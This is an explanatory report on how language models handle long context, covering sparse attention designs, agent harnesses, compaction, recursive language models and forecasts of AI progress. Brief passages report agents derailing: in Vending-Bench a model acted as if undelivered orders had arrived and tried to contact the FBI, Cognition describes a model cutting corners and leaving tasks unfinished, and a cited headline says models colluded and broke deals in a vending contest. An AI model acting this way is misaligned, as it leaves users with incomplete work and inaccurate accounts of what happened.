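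According to *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026), M3 uses sparse attention in 57 of its 60 layers. If the other three are dense and have the test model's dimensions, they would require more attention computation at a million tokens than the 57 sparse layers combined. The whole model would then need about one-twelfth the attention computation of a fully dense one.

To compare quality, MiniMax trained three versions of a model with 109 billion weights, each on 3 trillion tokens. One used dense attention throughout, one used sparse attention almost from the start, and the third switched from dense to sparse after 2.6 trillion tokens.

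| Test | Dense | Sparse from the start | Switched to sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 67.0 | 67.2 | 66.8 |
| Short reasoning puzzles (BBH) | 67.7 | 66.6 | 66.1 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 76.2 | 77.7 | 73.7 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 61.0 | 64.0 | 57.9 |
| RULER, 32,000 tokens | 75.0 | 77.5 | 75.7 |

The model trained with sparse attention from the start did as well as the dense one. The model switched to sparse attention late in training scored a few points lower in maths and programming. After further training on long text, the switched model scored 72.1 on RULER at 128,000 tokens, against 72.0 for the dense model. It was 1.4 points behind on word-counting tasks and 2.1 behind on picking out relevant documents, but ahead on others. Lai and colleagues still list "closing the residual long-context retrieval gap" as work to be done.

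These results largely resolve the concern about a loss of general ability, but they are much weaker evidence against the reported multi-hop reasoning problem that led to M2's return to dense attention. The closest long-input test in the paper is RULER's variable tracking, the x1, x2, x3 task, and both models scored above 96. A test that easy might not have revealed the problem in the earlier hybrids either.

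### Training on 4,000 tokens and testing on millions

Hierarchical sparse attention changes how a model learns to choose. The method works in four steps:

1. Cut the earlier text into chunks, typically of 64 tokens.
2. Have a small network summarise each chunk as one vector, its landmark.
3. Compare the current token with every landmark and keep the best-scoring chunks.
4. Run attention inside each chosen chunk separately, then mix the results in proportion to the chunks' scores.

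DSA's scorer needs a separate training signal, because next-token training can't adjust it through a hard choice of 2,048 tokens. In this model, the scores enter the output directly, so next-token training also improves the selection. The model still compares each token with every landmark, so its compute grows quadratically, with a small constant.

*Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Hierarchical Sparse Attention Models* (Leng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained on 4,000-token sequences and tested on inputs of up to 32 million tokens. On BABILong, which hides the facts of simple reasoning puzzles inside long books, the model kept high accuracy up to 8 million tokens. The accuracy of dense-attention models fell to nearly zero soon after inputs exceeded their training length.

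Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Every Token Counts*, scaled the idea up to a model with 8 billion weights, trained on 8 trillion tokens in sequences of at most 32,000. The model retrieved a single planted fact from 16 million tokens of text with almost perfect accuracy, and it matched a dense model of similar size on short general tests. When the model could attend freely to the latest 4,000 tokens from the beginning of training, it never learned to retrieve from farther back, so the researchers had to begin with a much smaller window.

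A smaller experiment tested whether models could find several facts hidden in a million tokens. A dense model with half a billion weights, trained at a length of 16,000 tokens, found none of them, while the hierarchical version scored 93 percent. That version was slightly worse than the dense model at predicting the next word in short text. Another version, with a different warm-up, was better than the dense model on short text but scored only 66 percent on the million-token test.

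These results weaken Amodei's claim that the losses come from training models at one length and serving them at another. The hierarchical models had an enormous mismatch between the two lengths and still retrieved well, partly because they used no position encoding for distant text. However, the results cover only retrieval and simple puzzles, and 1 percent of the larger models' training samples contained a planted fact and a question about it, in the format of the test.

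### Searching the text instead of scanning it

To make computation grow more slowly with the length of the text, a model has to find the right tokens without scoring all of them. Several teams have done this with methods borrowed from search engines. They group the keys, give each group a summary, and then group the groups, so that the summaries form a tree. The search for each new token starts at the top and follows only the most promising branches. The number of comparisons per token grows with the logarithm of the length, so reading a text of n tokens takes roughly n log n steps.

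No such search can be right on every input. Lufkin and colleagues note that attention would still need quadratic work if the text were random tokens and the model might have to retrieve any one of them. Books are easier to search. In Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B, the number of tokens that received most of a new token's attention grew more slowly than the length of the text. The pattern was less clear in an Nvidia model with no position encoding, which also lost more retrieval accuracy when the researchers converted it to tree search.

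With a six-level tree, the converted Qwen model attended to between 1 and 6 percent of the earlier tokens. It matched the dense version to within noise on mathematics, science and programming tests, but scored lower on RULER (93.3 against 96.0). The speed gains on very long contexts are estimates from a hardware model, since the team has not released an optimised program.

Kubicek and colleagues built and tested two versions: a one-level search, which compares each token with a summary for every group of about eight keys, and a tree. At ten million tokens on GLM-5.3-Flash, the one-level search scored 66.8 on RULER and the tree scored 55.8. They predict that the tree will process input text faster only beyond ten million tokens. At the context lengths sold today, then, the one-level search, with its smaller constant factor, is the better choice, and the tree's slower growth in compute is still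 mostly a theoretical advantage.

In the same work, Qwen3.8-27B with dense attention took 76 minutes on eight H200 chips to read ten million tokens before writing its first word. The one-level search, which has a smaller constant, cut this to about eight minutes. It also scored slightly higher than dense attention on RULER at that length, 63.9 against 59.9. On questions that require connecting facts across scientific papers, it scored 29.1 against 19.8, though both scores are poor.

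Other teams have also found that sparse attention outperforms dense attention far beyond a model's training length. In *Recursive Sparse Attention*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model with tree search at 32,000 tokens. It scored 60.5 on RULER at a million tokens, against 40.0 for the best alternative, a form of dense attention. Dilution probably explains part of the gap. The right token needs a score lead of 7.6 to get half the attention weight among 2,048 selected tokens, compared with 13.8 among a million, provided that the scorer has selected the right token.

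### Magic and SubQ

The most ambitious claims come from startups that have not explained their methods. In August 2024, Magic announced LTM-2-mini, a model with a 100-million-token window. Magic said that for each token written at that length, its method needed about a thousandth of the computation of attention in Llama 3.1 405B, and that one user took up a small fraction of a single H100's memory. As evidence, it reported a test of following chains of random codes, which a model can't compress or guess, and showed small programming demonstrations. It acknowledged that the model was far smaller than the leading ones. Magic does not appear to have since released a product that would let outsiders check these claims.

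Subquadratic has gone further and now sells a model. The company launched in May 2026 with $29 million in funding and a promised window of 12 million tokens (Dotson 2026, *Subquadratic releases Savant AI model*). Its Subquadratic Sparse Attention selects tokens by their content, like DeepSeek's, but the company says the computation needed for selection also grows only in proportion to the length of the context.

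The company behind SubQ-1.1-Small reports that one layer reading a million tokens does 64.5 times fewer operations than dense attention, and that doubling the text doubles the work. The model's June 2026 technical report treats the mechanism as outside its scope, so outsiders can't check why the work should grow linearly or on what kinds of text the selection would fail. The lower bounds on attention imply that it must fail on some, as long as the conjecture behind them holds.

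Subquadratic built SubQ-1.1-Small from an open-weight model with a 262,000-token window, replacing its attention and extending the window in stages to two million tokens. Most of the long-context training took place at one million tokens. Across the company's more than one hundred long-context experiments, the amount of such training was the most consistent predictor of better retrieval. This fits Amodei's advice to train at long context lengths, though Ramirez and colleagues note that they ran no controlled comparison between designs.

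The results reported at each length were:

- **128,000 tokens:** 99.1 percent on RULER, with the few errors mostly in counting words.
- **1 and 2 million:** 100 percent at finding a single planted code.
- **6 and 12 million:** 98 percent on the same task, at lengths the model had not trained on. It attended to 0.13 percent of token pairs at 12 million.

Each of the longer tests used 50 questions, so 98 percent means one miss, and the true rate could be as low as about 90 percent. One chart caption in the report gives 100 percent for all four lengths, which contradicts the text. More importantly, finding one code is almost no evidence of how well a model reasons over 12 million tokens.

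The report compares the model's reasoning with that of Anthropic and OpenAI products, but not with that of the dense model it started from. SubQ-1.1-Small scored 85.4 percent on graduate-level science questions, about two points below Claude Sonnet 4.6. On finance tasks that require many steps across business software, it scored 13 percent, compared with 16 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 8 percent for Sonnet 4.6. The model is evidently capable, but without the original's scores, nobody outside the company can tell how much the new attention weakened its reasoning.

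Subquadratic's benchmark record is also uneven. Its launch post, *How SSA Makes Long Context Practical* (2026), featured a score of 86.2 percent on MRCR, above Claude Opus 4.6's 78.3. The post said a third party had verified its benchmarks, but it gave two different speed gains for the same million tokens, 56.2 and 52.2. In June the company reported that the versions with the best MRCR scores were often worse at reading programs and contracts, and it came to rely on RULER instead. Outside verification of a score can't show how the method works or whether its computation grows linearly with context length.

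Subquadratic released Savant, a model with a four-million-token window, on December 2, 2026. According to the company, Savant starts answering after 10 seconds on a million tokens and 45 seconds on four million. That is 4.5 times as long for four times the text, whereas attention with quadratic cost would take up to 16 times as long. Customers can check these figures by timing the model themselves.

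Savant scored 92.6 percent on RULER at four million tokens, a much stronger result than finding one code. Its other scores look like those of a good mid-sized model:

| Test | Savant | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis across documents (AA-LCR) | 84.5 | 82.2 | 81.8 |
| Financial tasks (Fin-RATE) | 52.2 | 64.8 | 52.5 |
| Programming (DeepSWE) | 66.4 | 71.0 | 59.9 |
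| Graduate science (GPQA) | 92.4 | 95.6 | 89.6 |

AA-LCR has only 100 questions, so the lead there is too small to mean much. The gap to Sonnet on the other three benchmarks could come from the model's size or training as easily as from its attention.

The chief executive, Alex Whedon, told Dotson that Savant starts at four million tokens instead of 12 million so that customers can get used to the larger window. He said companies usually limit themselves to 100,000 or 200,000 tokens even when a model accepts a million.

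### Where the losses appear

Kubicek and colleagues ran the comparison that best isolates the effect of attention. They trained five models, each with half a billion weights, on the same 112 billion tokens. Every fourth layer used the attention under test, and the other layers were linear. The sparse versions all attended to about 2,560 tokens at a time.

| Attention | Easy science questions | RULER, 4,000 tokens | RULER, 128,000 tokens |
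|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 50.0 | 53.9 | 34.7 |
| Groups of similar keys (their own) | 54.6 | 52.2 | 32.2 |
| Scored blocks (an earlier DeepSeek design) | 53.8 | 39.4 | 19.2 |
| Tree of blocks | 52.2 | 56.2 | 14.6 |
| Latest tokens only | 53.9 | 26.7 | 3.0 |

On long inputs, three of the four lower-compute methods lost almost half of the dense model's score or more. The science questions alone would suggest that all four performed as well as dense attention. The error in predicting the next token also barely reflected the losses, as it was only 3 percent higher for the scored blocks than for dense attention.

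Results also depend on how a developer adds sparse attention to a model. Lufkin and colleagues attached MiniMax's scorer to an already trained Qwen model and trained only the scorer. The resulting model performed close to their own tree method on mathematics and science, but it did much worse on retrieval and scored 12.7 points lower on LongBench v2. MiniMax trains the whole model to work with the sparse attention and reported much better results. A poor result from a quick conversion is therefore weak evidence against the method.

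All these comparisons rely mostly on RULER, whose multi-hop tasks are easier than GraphWalks or the tasks on which MiniMax's hybrids failed. The best sparse methods now lose very little accuracy on retrieval at up to 128,000 tokens. There is less public evidence on long chains of reasoning, and the most informative is still MiniMax's decision to abandon a more efficient design that had passed its benchmarks.

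Some of the performance lost at great length isn't caused by sparse attention. In Kubicek and colleagues' tests of up to ten million tokens, performance fell most on finding one item among many similar ones and naming the most common words, with both sparse and dense attention.

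## How working agents handle more text than the window holds

An agent is a model that repeatedly takes an action, such as running a program or sending an email, reads the result and chooses the next action. Each action and result adds to its history, and on a long job the history outgrows the window. Epoch AI estimates that a million tokens cover only about half an hour for an agent that works by watching a screen.

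The software that runs this loop is called a harness. It assembles the text the model receives at each step, runs the tools the model calls, and stores whatever doesn't fit in the window. Tests of agents therefore measure a model and a harness together.

### Agents that went off course

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had models run a simulated vending machine business with $500 in cash and a fee of $2 a day. The model ordered stock by email, set prices and sent a helper to refill the machine. Each of these jobs is easy, but a run lasted up to 2,000 messages.

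Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model, averaged a final net worth of $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. In its worst run it sold nothing. In its shortest run it acted as though its orders had arrived when they hadn't yet, failed to restock the machine, and sent emails saying the business was closing. When the $2 fee kept coming out of its account, it tried to contact the FBI. Every model had runs that derailed, and they rarely recovered.

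Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these failures and the moment the agent's memory filled up, which suggests that lack of room wasn't the cause. Epoch AI cites Vending-Bench as a case of models derailing well before their advertised windows are full, but those windows could hardly have filled, because in most of the experiments the harness sent only the latest 30,000 tokens of history. The benchmark therefore can't show what happens as a long window fills, though it does show that an agent can derail with a short one, perhaps because an early misreading stays in the recent history and later steps build on it.

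Vending-Bench 2 lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers and late deliveries, according to Epoch AI. At a 2026 conference, the benchmark's maker, Andon Labs, put its length at about 2,000 turns, compared with 175 or fewer for the other agent tests on its slide. AI Engineer (2026) also describes a chart from the talk in which Claude Opus 4.7 finished with the most money, ahead of GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5. Opus 4.7's MRCR score had fallen by more than half, so the ability to return the third of eight poems is evidently a poor predictor of how well a model runs a shop for a year. In a later contest between three newer models, Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

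### Wrapping up early

In September 2025 Cognition rebuilt its programming agent, Devin, around Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) reports that the model took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished when it estimated that its window was nearly full, a behaviour Cognition's engineers named "context anxiety". Its estimates of the remaining space were precise but consistently too low, so it did this even with plenty of space left. Reminders to keep going worked only when the engineers put them at both the beginning and the end of the prompt.

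They then switched on the million-token version of the window, which Anthropic was still testing, but never let the agent use more than 200,000 tokens. The model stopped rushing. This is close to a controlled experiment, since the cap on the text stayed at 200,000 tokens while the model's information about its limit changed. The early stopping must have come mostly from a learned habit rather than from difficulty handling that much text.

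Anthropic saw the same behaviour in its own agents. Summarising the history wasn't enough to stop it in Sonnet 4.5, so Anthropic's engineers cleared the window and started a fresh agent with a written handover. The behaviour was largely gone in Claude Opus 4.5, so they dropped the resets. They concluded that each part of a harness rests on an assumption about what the model can't do alone, and that these assumptions become outdated. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) repeats the warning. It also applies to evidence from agents, because an agent built around the weaknesses of 2025 models may include workarounds that a 2026 model doesn't need.

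### Compaction and what it loses

The commonest remedy for a full window is compaction:

1. The harness counts the tokens in the history until they reach a set limit.
2. A model writes a summary of the work so far.
3. The harness replaces the old messages with the summary, and the agent carries on from there.

The agent loses whatever the summary leaves out. OpenAI's examples are why a fix failed and how a component behaves. An agent without a record of why a fix failed may try it again.

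Losses accumulate when an agent compacts its history repeatedly. If each summary keeps a given detail with a probability of 90 percent, the chance that the detail survives eight rounds is 43 percent. Chen Zhang (2026), in *The Ultra-Long Context Paradox*, estimates that an agent with a 128,000-token window compacts its history eight times in four hours, while a million-token window may last the whole session. Zhang, who builds long-context attention himself, considers this the best argument for longer windows. Keeping the old text on disk only partly solves the problem, because a model must notice that something is missing before it can look for it. Zhang's main example is a model with a million-token window that worked on a video editor for 11.5 hours, but this doesn't show that the same model would have failed with a shorter window.

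Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) measured the loss from summarising in *Recursive Language Models* by giving GPT-5 summaries of long inputs. It scored 70.5 percent on research questions that needed a few documents out of a thousand, but 0.1 percent on questions that required comparing nearly every pair of entries in a list, the same as when it read the list directly. GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model, wrote the summaries, so a better summariser might have kept more. But compaction depends on being able to discard most of the text, and some tasks don't allow that.

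### Notes, files and search

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it introduced an experimental feature that changes how its programming agent, Codex, handles a full window. The agent keeps notes that carry over from one window to the next, instead of repeatedly compressing everything into a single summary. It can also search the messages and tool outputs from earlier windows, for example to find a test result it never wrote down. OpenAI planned to make the feature the default for Astra within weeks but published no scores for it.

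Notes work only if the model writes down the right things and later reads them. In Vending-Bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long summary every day and never opened one. Cognition found that Sonnet 4.5's notes sometimes left out important details of the task, and that its agent Devin did worse when it relied on those notes alone. Occasionally Sonnet 4.5 used more tokens on notes than on solving the problem.

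Newer models seem better at using stored notes. Anthropic reports that in the Slay the Spire comparison, notes helped Claude Fable 5 three times as much as Opus 4.8, and that Fable 5 reached the final act three times more often. The company published only these ratios, so the absolute gains could be large or small.

An agent can also leave a large body of text in files and search it instead of reading it all. Keyword search finds exact strings, and semantic search finds passages with a similar meaning. *LongHarness Bench* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tests how well this works. In one task, 15 of 700 memos contradict facts established in the others. No single memo looks wrong, because each contradiction appears only when the reader combines two other memos.

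GPT-5.6 Sol found exactly the right 15 memos in 44 percent of cases when it read everything at once. With semantic search it managed only 6 percent, because the search returned memos on related subjects but missed the pair that exposed the error. The same model got 100 percent with mini-swe-agent, a simple agent that lets it work with files and shell commands. The agent collected the facts in a table, checked every claim with a script, and cost half as much as direct reading. Semantic search did raise the score from 44 to 52 percent in another task, finding pairs of programs that do the same thing, where a similar-looking program was at least a plausible answer.

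### Recursive Language Models

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab's method, which they call a Recursive Language Model or RLM, keeps the user's entire input out of the model's window. It uses an interactive Python session, which runs code piece by piece and remembers its variables:

1. The harness stores the input in the session as one long string.
2. It tells the model only how long the string is, how it begins and how to access it.
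3. The model writes code to look at parts of the string, split it up or search it.
4. The harness runs the code and shows the model only a shortened version of whatever the code prints.
5. The code can also call a model on any piece of the string and store its answer in a variable.
6. When the code sets a variable named Final, the harness returns its contents as the answer.

Suppose the input is a list of several thousand questions, and the user wants to know how many ask about a place. The model can write a Python loop that splits the list into chunks, has a second model label the questions in each chunk, and adds up the labels. No call has to handle much text, and the program counts the labels exactly.

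Like RLMs, ordinary programming agents can run code and start helper agents, but Zhang and colleagues point to three differences. An ordinary agent usually begins with the user's input in its window. It has to write the final answer itself, so its window limits the answer's length. It also has to request each helper separately, whereas an RLM can start thousands of calls from a short loop.

They tested the method with GPT-5, which had a window of 272,000 tokens, and used the cheaper GPT-5-mini for the calls on pieces. At a recursion depth of zero, the code can't call a model. At depth one it can call an ordinary model, and at greater depths it can call RLMs, which can make their own calls. The table gives scores in percent and the average cost per question.

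| Method, all with GPT-5 | Questions about code, up to 4.2M tokens | Research questions, 6M–11M tokens | Labelling and counting, 131,000 tokens | Comparing pairs, 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reading | 24.0 ($0.13) | too long | 44.0 ($0.14) | 0.1 ($0.16) |
| Compaction | 58.0 ($1.31) | 70.5 ($0.57) | 46.0 ($0.13) | 0.1 ($0.13) |
| OpenCode, input in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
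| RLM, depth 0 | 58.0 ($0.18) | 88.0 ($0.44) | 36.0 ($0.37) | 43.9 ($0.69) |
| RLM, depth 1 | 62.0 ($0.11) | 91.3 ($0.99) | 56.0 ($0.43) | 58.0 ($0.33) |
| RLM, depth 3 | 58.0 ($0.15) | 92.0 ($0.51) | 58.0 ($0.51) | 76.0 ($0.39) |

A model with a 272,000-token window answered nine in ten questions about a collection of up to 11 million tokens, for less than a dollar per question. Zhang and colleagues estimate that just feeding that much text to GPT-5-mini would cost between $1.50 and $2.75.

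Most of that success came from keeping the text outside the window rather than from recursion. OpenCode, an ordinary programming agent, did slightly better than the depth-1 RLM on the two longest tasks once the researchers put the input in a file. Recursion mattered when nearly all the text was relevant. On the pairs task, each added level of recursion helped, and OpenCode scored below 5 percent. However, the pairs task has only 20 questions and the counting task has 50, so a four-point difference on the counting task amounts to two questions.

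Costs also varied widely between runs. The median RLM run was cheaper than the median direct call, but a few runs in which the model had difficulty finding an answer raised the average.

Recursion also depends on how well the model writes code. The open model Qwen3-Coder's score on the counting task fell from 48 percent at depth one to 26 percent at depth two, because its frequent syntax errors spread to the calls below. Training can help. Zhang and colleagues trained the small Qwen3-8B on 1,000 examples of a larger model working as an RLM, which took 48 hours of H100 time. Its scores on tasks unrelated to the training examples rose by a median of 28 percent in the same harness. A model with 4 billion weights practised the MRCR task with two identical requests in at most 64,000 tokens, and the skill carried over to eight requests in up to a million tokens.

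### Attempts to reproduce the result

Daren Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, ran the published code for recursive language models (RLMs) with two other models on 20 questions per test. On the counting task, DeepSeek-V3.2's score rose from 0 to 42.1 percent when it ran as an RLM, while Kimi K2's fell from 86.6 to 60.0 percent. Both did worse with a second level of recursion. On a simple retrieval task, both models had perfect scores on their own and lower scores as RLMs. DeepSeek's time per question on that task rose from 3.6 seconds to 89.3 with one level of recursion and 344.5 with two. In one two-level run, the model was supposed to find a planted "magic number" but returned the magic numbers of nuclear physics.

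Part of DeepSeek's 42-point gain may come from formatting answers correctly rather than finding more of them. Wang noted that in an early run that scored zero, the model had found the answers but hadn't put them in the required format.

*Recursive Language Models on Commodity Hardware* (Priyank Patel, 2026) tested the method on a laptop with a 2-billion-parameter model. The RLM scored lower than direct reading at 16,000 tokens, the same at 32,000 and higher at 64,000. These results are weak support for the method because the laptop's limited memory cut off most of the long inputs before the model could read them directly. Patel also extrapolated the RLM's score at 128,000 tokens from an unfinished run.

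Larger tests gave mixed results too. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (Lumer and Paul, 2026) replaced the plain model calls with complete agents that have their own files and tools. This scored 81.4 percent on 199 Oolong questions, against 71.8 for Codex, with both using GPT-5. *Prime Agent* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an RLM-based harness that also keeps the full history on disk after each compaction. On Oolong, it beat a simpler harness by 28 points with GLM-5.2, but its advantage mostly disappeared against harnesses from the model's own maker. It scored 2 points below Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 5 and 4 points above OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol.

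Pham and colleagues tested the method on inputs of roughly 100,000 tokens, which the models could also read directly. The table gives the average over four tasks, counting an answer only if it was exactly right.

| Model | Direct reading | RLM | mini-swe-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.0% ($0.82) | 53.5% ($4.30) | 68.0% ($0.82) |
| GLM-5.3 | 9.5% ($0.95) | 27.0% ($5.48) | 42.5% ($3.00) |
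| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10.0% ($0.16) | 10.5% ($0.71) | 25.0% ($0.55) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.0% ($0.34) | 7.5% ($5.66) | 33.0% ($5.32) |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.0% ($0.64) | 0.5% ($6.65) | 0.5% ($4.03) |

The RLM did badly on tasks where splitting the input didn't make the hard part easier. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it sorted 200 programs by purpose, but many programs in each group differed only in small ways, so it had too many candidates left for the final comparison. It found all the matching pairs in 2 percent of attempts, at $7.86 per attempt. Reading the input directly found them all in 44 percent, at $0.78 per attempt.

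The core idea of leaving the input outside the window and working on it with code has held up well. The recursive calls are worthwhile on some tasks and wasteful on others, and nobody has a reliable way to tell which in advance.

### The same model at 62.7 and 99.9 percent

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. The score depends on how few actions the player needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for Astra in two harnesses. The standard harness, used for every company's models, carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The second preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and uses compaction when the conversation gets long.

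| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, reasoning kept and compaction | Cost, standard harness | Cost, reasoning kept and compaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The well-known scores of 62.7 and 99.9 are the best results from each harness, at different effort settings. At equal effort, the gap is between 36 and 81 points. In the games that Astra solved in both harnesses, the second used 49 percent fewer tokens and ran about 3.7 times as fast.

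OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the standard harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and using compaction instead of dropping old messages raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, with a sixth of the output tokens.

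Both setups gave GPT-5.6 Sol room for about the same amount of text. OpenAI set its limit at 175,000 tokens instead of 175,000 characters, but the text is mostly game grids, which its tokenizer splits into about one token per character. The improvement therefore came from the window's contents, not its length.

OpenAI and ARC Prize changed both settings together, so their scores don't show how much each contributed. With reasoning switched off, Astra gained 61 points. If that setting leaves no private reasoning to keep, most of the gain must have come from handling the history better. In the standard harness, Astra also scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low effort, plausibly because a model without private reasoning does its thinking in visible notes, which the harness keeps.

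The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra's 99.9 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent came from different harnesses. Many reports treat the whole difference as progress between models, and the article admits that The Next Web's own launch coverage missed the change of harness. Harnesses with more tools produce similar jumps. Strands Agents, which makes one such harness, reports 99.95 percent with Opus 5, a model that officially scores about 30 percent. ARC Prize treats results with code tools as a separate category because the people in its human tests had no such tools.

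### Whether the window is still the limit

These results could mean that developers don't need much longer windows and that Amodei's engineering problem matters less than it seems. GPT-5 answered questions about 11 million tokens with a window one-fortieth that size. Astra came close to a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 while compacting its history, and Karten and colleagues kept an agent working on a model-training contest for 85.5 hours.

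But if a harness helps on inputs that already fit in the window, it must be making up for something other than a lack of room. With a harness, GPT-5's score on the pairs task rose from 0.1 to 76 percent on 32,000 tokens of input, about an eighth of its window. GLM-5.3 more than quadrupled its score on Pham and colleagues' tasks once it could use files and scripts. OpenAI also writes that working with a fuller window "can slightly impair performance" in its models, and Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* describes developers who must choose between cutting an agent's history and accepting worse results.

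Not all of this gain is evidence that models read long text badly. A script that puts 2,500 statements in a table and checks every combination would also beat a careful human reader, and would do so on a short text as well. To isolate the effect of length, a study would have to give the model the same tools on a short version of the task, and none of these did.

The benefit also shrinks as models improve. In Pham and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 8 points higher with the best harness than when reading directly, but lower with the other three. The view that workarounds exist because reading directly is worse therefore fits the models of 2025 and today's weaker open models quite well. It fits the strongest models of late 2026 only on certain tasks, mainly those that need exact bookkeeping over the whole text.

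Watching agents in use won't settle whether long context is an engineering cost or a limit on reasoning, because the cheaper choice is so often also the more accurate one. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, an agent pays about nine times as much per step with a 900,000-token history as with a 100,000-token one. A company that compacts at 100,000 tokens may be saving money, saving time or avoiding mistakes, and its customers can't tell which from the product. Even when a harness is both cheaper and better, as on ARC-AGI-3, the result doesn't show how the model would have done with its entire history in the window and no limit on spending. Neither OpenAI nor ARC Prize reported such a run.

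OpenAI trains its models the same way it deploys them, with their reasoning retained and long conversations summarised. A model trained this way may do poorly with a million tokens of raw history because it has rarely been trained on that much. It would then work better with compaction because of an earlier decision by OpenAI, perhaps made to reduce cost, but an outsider could not tell this from a limit on ability.

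## What long context implies for forecasts of AI progress

A model's weights stay the same while customers use it, so it doesn't get better at a particular job the way an employee does. Epoch AI calls this one of the biggest obstacles to making AI useful in real work. A long enough context window might remove this obstacle, because a model could hold months of work in its context and learn from it. If that works, a forecast of when AI will do whole jobs depends partly on how fast windows grow and how well models use them.

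### Context as a substitute for learning on the job

Amodei's case rests on two abilities that models already have. Broad training gives a model more knowledge than any one person has, and in-context learning lets it adapt to the task at hand. He told Patel that in-context learning is like human learning on the job, but "a little weaker and a little short term". He thought the two together might be enough for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", though he wasn't certain and said there may be gaps. He treats continual learning, in which a single model keeps learning after its release, as a separate project with a good chance of success within a year or two. Lengthening the context is one of his ideas for achieving it.

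His best example is programming. A new engineer may need six months to understand a large codebase, while a model can read the code into its context window and start work. Patel answered that programming is unusual because the code is a written memory of the project. His video editors spend months learning what his audience likes, what he likes and how to balance the two, and most of that knowledge exists only in their heads. He had tried for years to build tools for jobs such as picking the best clips from a transcript. He rated the models' work seven out of ten and said he had no way to help them improve as he would help an employee.

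This objection is strong, but it depends partly on what people write down, and an office could record its editors' drafts, comments and calls. Amodei expected an AI editor to study the history of past edits, read what viewers say online and question the staff. Whether that would work depends on how big the record is and on whether a model can learn a skill from it.

Epoch AI makes a similar case and counts any ability to keep using new information as continual learning, whether or not the weights change. It considers the objection that a text summary of past work loses tacit knowledge, the kind people have but can't easily state. It mainly answers that a model with a much longer window would need to summarise much less. The model could also use idle hours to reorganise what it has seen, or store it as a trained KV cache, which might hold more than text does. Epoch proposes these methods but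 doesn't report a system that learned a job this way.

A model does not need perfect recall to succeed. An employee who read a manual a year ago still has the skill it taught, even though they have forgotten the wording. A model that retained skills this way would be good enough, even if it failed a test like MRCR on its own work history.

### How many tokens a job takes

Epoch bases its estimates on a recording of a worker's screen. It assumes two images a second at 250 tokens each, or 500 tokens a second. At that rate, a million tokens cover about half an hour of recording, ten million cover five and a half hours, and ten billion cover 231 days, which Epoch gives as eight months.

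Those eight months are for a recording that runs day and night. Under Epoch's assumptions, someone who works eight hours a day would need almost 700 working days, or nearly three years, to fill ten billion tokens.

Text takes far fewer tokens. Epoch assumes that a person reads 30,000 tokens a day and thinks for six hours at the speed of speech (125 words a minute), which adds 60,000. It rounds the total up to 100,000 tokens a day, or about 35 million a year, counting every day of the year. The table applies both rates to a working year of 250 eight-hour days.

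| What the record contains | One day | Six months | One year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen images | 14.4 million | 1.8 billion | 3.6 billion |
| Text read and thoughts | 100,000 | 12.5 million | 25 million |

The two records differ by a factor of 144, so the forecast depends almost entirely on whether text can record what a worker learns. Text probably can't record everything a video editor learns. Watching one of Patel's three-hour interviews once would take 5.4 million tokens at Epoch's rate, over five times the context window of any leading model.

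The text estimate also has a weakness, since two thirds of it is the worker's own thoughts, which no recording can capture. A model would have to generate its own thoughts about the material, and output tokens cost several times as much as input tokens.

With the dimensions of Llama 3.1 405B, a KV cache for a year of text, at 35 million tokens, would fill 18 terabytes, or the memory of about 226 H100 chips. A year of screen recording, at ten billion tokens, would need about 64,500 chips for a single user. If Anthropic sold a 35-million-token window at Claude Fable 5.2's rate for cached input, each step of an agent that kept the year of text in context would cost $7. At a hundred steps a day, the agent would cost $700 a day before output. That is expensive but conceivable, and more efficient attention could lower the cost. The screen recording is out of reach for any model that keeps a full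 cache, so Amodei's description of long context as engineering is much more plausible for a year of text than for a year of images.

### Windows stopped growing and models got better at using them

Epoch reported that context lengths had been growing about 30-fold a year. It argued that even a fraction of that pace would bring the consequences of longer contexts very soon. The table shows the context windows of leading models by release date.

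| Release | Model | Window in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | GPT-3 | 2,000 |
| May 2023 | Claude | 100,000 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 128,000 |
| February 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1 million |
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 million |
| April 2025 | GPT-4.1 | 1 million |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 272,000 (input only) |
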